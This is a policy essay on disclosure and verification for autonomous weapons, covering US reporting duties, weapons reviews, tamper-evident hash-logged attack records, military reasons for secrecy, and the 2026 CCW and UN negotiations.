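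The reporting duty in Coons and Reed's bill is weaker. Every January until 2037, the Pentagon would send the committees a report on "the administration of this section", but the bill doesn't specify what the report must contain. The Pentagon could name every weapon it had reviewed or merely describe its procedures. It wouldn't have to publish the report either. An unclassified table of approvals, refusals and waivers would fix much of this with little burden.

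### Weapons reviews that states keep to themselves

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires more than 170 states to conduct weapons reviews, but only a minority are known to have a standing procedure for them, and hardly any publish the results. Britain published an account in 2016 of how its lawyers conduct these reviews, but it doesn't show what they concluded about any weapon.

A few older American reviews are public. In 1997, *The Army Lawyer* printed a review of a new combat shotgun by the military lawyer W. Hays Parks. It covered the weapon's history, its expected uses and the legal objections to it. This information would not have helped an enemy much, because how shotguns work is common knowledge. In a review of an autonomous weapon, the most important evidence is how often the software mistakes something harmless for a target, and an enemy could use that information.

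A government could still publish the conditions its lawyers attach when they approve a weapon. They might approve a drone only for use at sea, or only where no civilians are present. Outsiders could compare these conditions with a later attack, even without seeing the test data. If wreckage of the drone turned up in a town, they would know that the government had broken or changed its rules.

### Why inspectors can't just count autonomous weapons

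Inspectors can count missiles and tanks, but they can't see a drone's search mode from outside, and a technician may be able to load or remove it in minutes. This makes sampling unreliable. Suppose 500 of an army's 10,000 drones have a forbidden search mode. An inspector who examines 20 drones at random has about a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of missing all 500. Examining 60 lowers the chance to about 5 percent. But if the army hears about the visit a day earlier, it can remove the software from the 500 drones and restore it afterwards, and the inspector would find nothing however many drones were in the sample.

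Access to the software would help but would not settle everything. In a program with fixed rules, an engineer can look for the line that orders an attack. A learned image classifier stores what it recognises in millions of numbers, so the engineer would have to run it on many pictures to learn what it treats as a target. The decision to attack may also happen outside the drone, in a ground station or elsewhere in the network.

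Some physical limits would be easier to inspect, such as a switch that arms the warhead only while a radio link to an operator is working. But armies want autonomous drones largely because jamming cuts such links, so they have little reason to accept this switch.

### Recording attacks so that nobody can rewrite the record

If outsiders can't inspect the weapon reliably, they could instead check attacks after they happen. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, who favoured banning autonomous weapons, proposed this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). States would keep protected records to show that a person had controlled each attack. A system of this kind works in six steps:

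1. Before an attack, the weapon's control system records its software version, the time and the operator's identity.
2. During the attack, it saves the images the operator saw, the target, and every command with its time.
3. A computer turns the complete record into a fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the data.
4. The army immediately sends the fingerprint to a body that it doesn't control, such as a treaty organisation.
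5. The army keeps the record itself secret.
6. If someone questions the attack, the army shows the record to investigators, who calculate the fingerprint again and compare the two.

The third step uses a cryptographic hash function. The same record always produces the same fingerprint, and changing one letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second record with the same fingerprint, or to recover a record from its fingerprint. A rival might still guess a very short record by calculating fingerprints for every likely version. The system prevents this by adding a long random number to each record before calculating its fingerprint.

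Suppose a drone destroys a truck at 14:02. The record, number 212, shows that software selected the truck and no operator approved the strike. At 14:03, the treaty organisation receives the record's fingerprint, which begins with 7c41. Two weeks later, villagers say the truck was carrying civilians, and another government asks to see the record. An officer changes "selected by software" to "selected by operator" before handing it over. When the investigators calculate the fingerprint, it begins with e09b, so they know someone has altered the record. If the officer deletes the record instead, the treaty organisation still has a fingerprint for number 212 and can ask where the record went.

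Now suppose the unit had switched off the recorder before the attack. The drone hits the truck, but no record 212 exists and no fingerprint reaches the treaty organisation. The next recorded attack becomes number 212, so the sequence has no gap. The system exposes altered and deleted records, but not attacks that nobody logged.

Other evidence can narrow this loophole. If a unit received 100 attack drones and has 38 left, it has used or lost 62. If its log lists only 55 attacks, it must account for the other seven. Some may have crashed or been jammed, so this check depends on honest records of losses. A serial number in the wreckage would be stronger evidence, because investigators could ask for that drone's log.

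A fingerprint also proves only that the record has not changed since the army lodged it. If the software writes "approved by operator" after every strike, including those no operator approved, the false records will still have valid fingerprints. Investigators would need to test the recorder as well as read its records.

The method suits some systems better than others. A drone without a radio link can't send a fingerprint when it attacks, and its own explosion may destroy the record. Its crew could submit a fingerprint before launch that covers the search area, the permitted kinds of target and the software version. That would show what a person had approved, though not why the drone chose one truck over another. Software that ranks targets for officers, such as Maven, is much easier to log because it runs on headquarters computers that stay connected and aren't destroyed in the strike.

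Even a sealed fingerprint reveals that something happened at a certain time, so an army might fear that a burst of fingerprints would reveal the start of an offensive. The army could combine an hour's records into a single fingerprint and still be able to open one record later without opening the rest, but someone would then have up to an hour to alter a record before the army lodged the fingerprint.

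A country could begin without a treaty. In the United States, the Pentagon could deposit fingerprints with the Government Accountability Office, which already audits Pentagon AI projects. Foreign governments might not trust the result, but Congress could check whether the Pentagon had changed its account of an attack.

### The military case for secrecy

Armies have good reasons to withhold some of these records. An enemy who learns that a drone recognises trucks by their shape and engine heat can disguise the shape and cover the engine. Even a published error rate can help the enemy if it shows, for example, that the drone performs badly in fog.

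Uncertainty also has military value. An enemy that doesn't know whether a drone will continue its attack after losing its link has to prepare for both, and may spend money on guns and nets as well as jammers. An army whose autonomous drones work badly benefits in the same way if its enemy believes they work well.

Bargaining gives governments another reason for secrecy. A government that expects to negotiate limits may not want to reveal what it could trade away, or how far it has fallen behind. If it is the only one to disclose its weapons, its rivals gain information without having to disclose their own.

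The first argument mostly concerns technical details. A ministry could disclose that a drone has a search mode and what broad class of target it searches for, without revealing how the software recognises that class. It could also publish error rates after a delay. If engineers retrain the software every few weeks, an enemy would learn little about the current version from a two-year-old figure. Publishing yearly totals of reviews and waivers would be even safer.

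Deception is harder to reconcile with disclosure because a public statement removes the uncertainty the army wants. Outsiders can probably expect no more than a closed report to legislators or an inspector. The report's value depends on whether its recipients have the technical staff to understand it and the freedom to object.

Cryptography could partly solve the bargaining problem. Two governments could each write a full declaration of their autonomous weapons, exchange only cryptographic fingerprints of the declarations, and open the declarations later, part by part. Neither would have to reveal its weapons first, and the fingerprints would prevent either from rewriting its declaration after seeing the other's. Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear warheads in 2019. Inspectors would still have to check whether the declarations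 were true.

None of these arguments justifies hiding a mistake to avoid embarrassment. Officials attribute the strike on the school in Minab to an outdated database entry and ignored warnings. An enemy would learn little of use from a published summary of those errors.

### What the September text asks states to disclose

The expert group that characterised autonomous weapons on 4 September also agreed on other elements of a possible international instrument. The text was not yet public two days later, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, now lists the group's final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

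The group's chair summarised the elements at a preparatory meeting the following week as the law of war, human judgment and control, measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and responsibility for its use (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). The risk measures are based on a requirement that the use and likely effects of a weapon can be understood, so a state would have to know how its weapon behaves. The chair did not mention any duty to show this knowledge to other states.

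Türkiye went further before the adoption, saying that nothing in the report requires states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology, according to the United Nations transcript. It also said that each state should carry out legal reviews according to its own obligations, which matters because Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I. Türkiye's interpretation does not bind other states. No delegation responded when the chair invited further comments.

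Earlier drafts also required little disclosure. The expert group's December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, left the exchange of experience with legal reviews voluntary and subject to national security and commercial limits. It also allowed states to keep a minimum number of unlawful autonomous weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions contains a similar exception, but states that use it must report how many munitions they keep and what they do with them. At consultations in January 2026, a participant objected that the draft had copied the exception but left out the reporting requirement, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

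The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons' amended protocol on mines already requires states to report every year on matters such as training, mine clearance and national laws. A similar duty for autonomous weapons could cover approvals, weapons reviews and serious incidents. States could adopt it without first working out how to inspect software.

Much of the argument in September was about human control. According to the news agency RBC-Ukraine, the US and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours revising the text and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. The requirement to check targets would also have mattered for disclosure, because a state that must check each target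 has a reason to record that it did.

### The mandate of 21 November

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. Support for stronger rules was wide, but every party had to agree. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate from the expert group's text. Of these, 66 belonged to the CCW, just over half of its 128 members.

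Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2026) and other groups asked for a protocol within one year. The ICRC (2026) wanted any binding instrument to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. It also wanted to limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, rather than civilian objects that an army is using.

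Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 was weakened. By Friday afternoon it had become a "framework protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 both had been removed. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years.

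The expert group will develop that instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the law of war and which they can only regulate. The part of the mandate that Løvold quotes does not require any disclosure.

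Accounts differ on the American role. Løvold, who writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, holds the United States and Russia jointly responsible. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of a report in *The Guardian*, diplomats said that the Russian delegation deliberately stalled, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. In both accounts, the United States did not want binding rules.

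Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye were among the other states that preferred a non-binding agreement, according to RBC-Ukraine. France and Germany had joined a statement by 42 states in September 2025 calling for negotiations, but Bruun and colleagues note that the statement did not specify whether the result should be binding. RBC-Ukraine lists China, Iran and Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one.

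The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The mandate still allows for a binding treaty, but any member can block it in 2028.

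### The General Assembly and the military AI summit

The UN General Assembly can act without consensus. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in its disarmament committee that called for negotiations on an instrument, according to the ICRC statement in Anews. Such a resolution shows the level of support but is not binding. States that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the UN, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They would not need Russian or American consent, but a treaty without those two countries would give outsiders no new access to their records.

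The Assembly has a separate process on military AI that is not limited to autonomous weapons. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that a 2025 resolution provided for three days of talks among governments in 2026, with a summary by UNODA. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024 but voted against this one, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The talks let governments exchange views but did not require them to bring any records.

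Spain hosted the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in February 2026. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the summit's declaration. The signatories included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. Volpi Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that more than 60 countries, including the United States, had signed at the previous summit in Seoul. The United States, China, Israel and Russia did not sign in 2026.

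The declaration is voluntary. It draws on a report by a commission of experts, which recommended human responsibility throughout a system's life, permanent talks among governments and a network of specialists. As Volpi Hiebert describes them, these proposals include no inspections and no duty to publish reviews or incidents.

The signatories could add such duties among themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* argues that middle powers should continue the summits whether or not the United States and China take part. A shared form for reporting weapons reviews would be a modest first project. Britain, France and Ukraine have recent combat experience or advanced weapons programmes, so their reports would test whether a government can disclose this much without helping its enemies.
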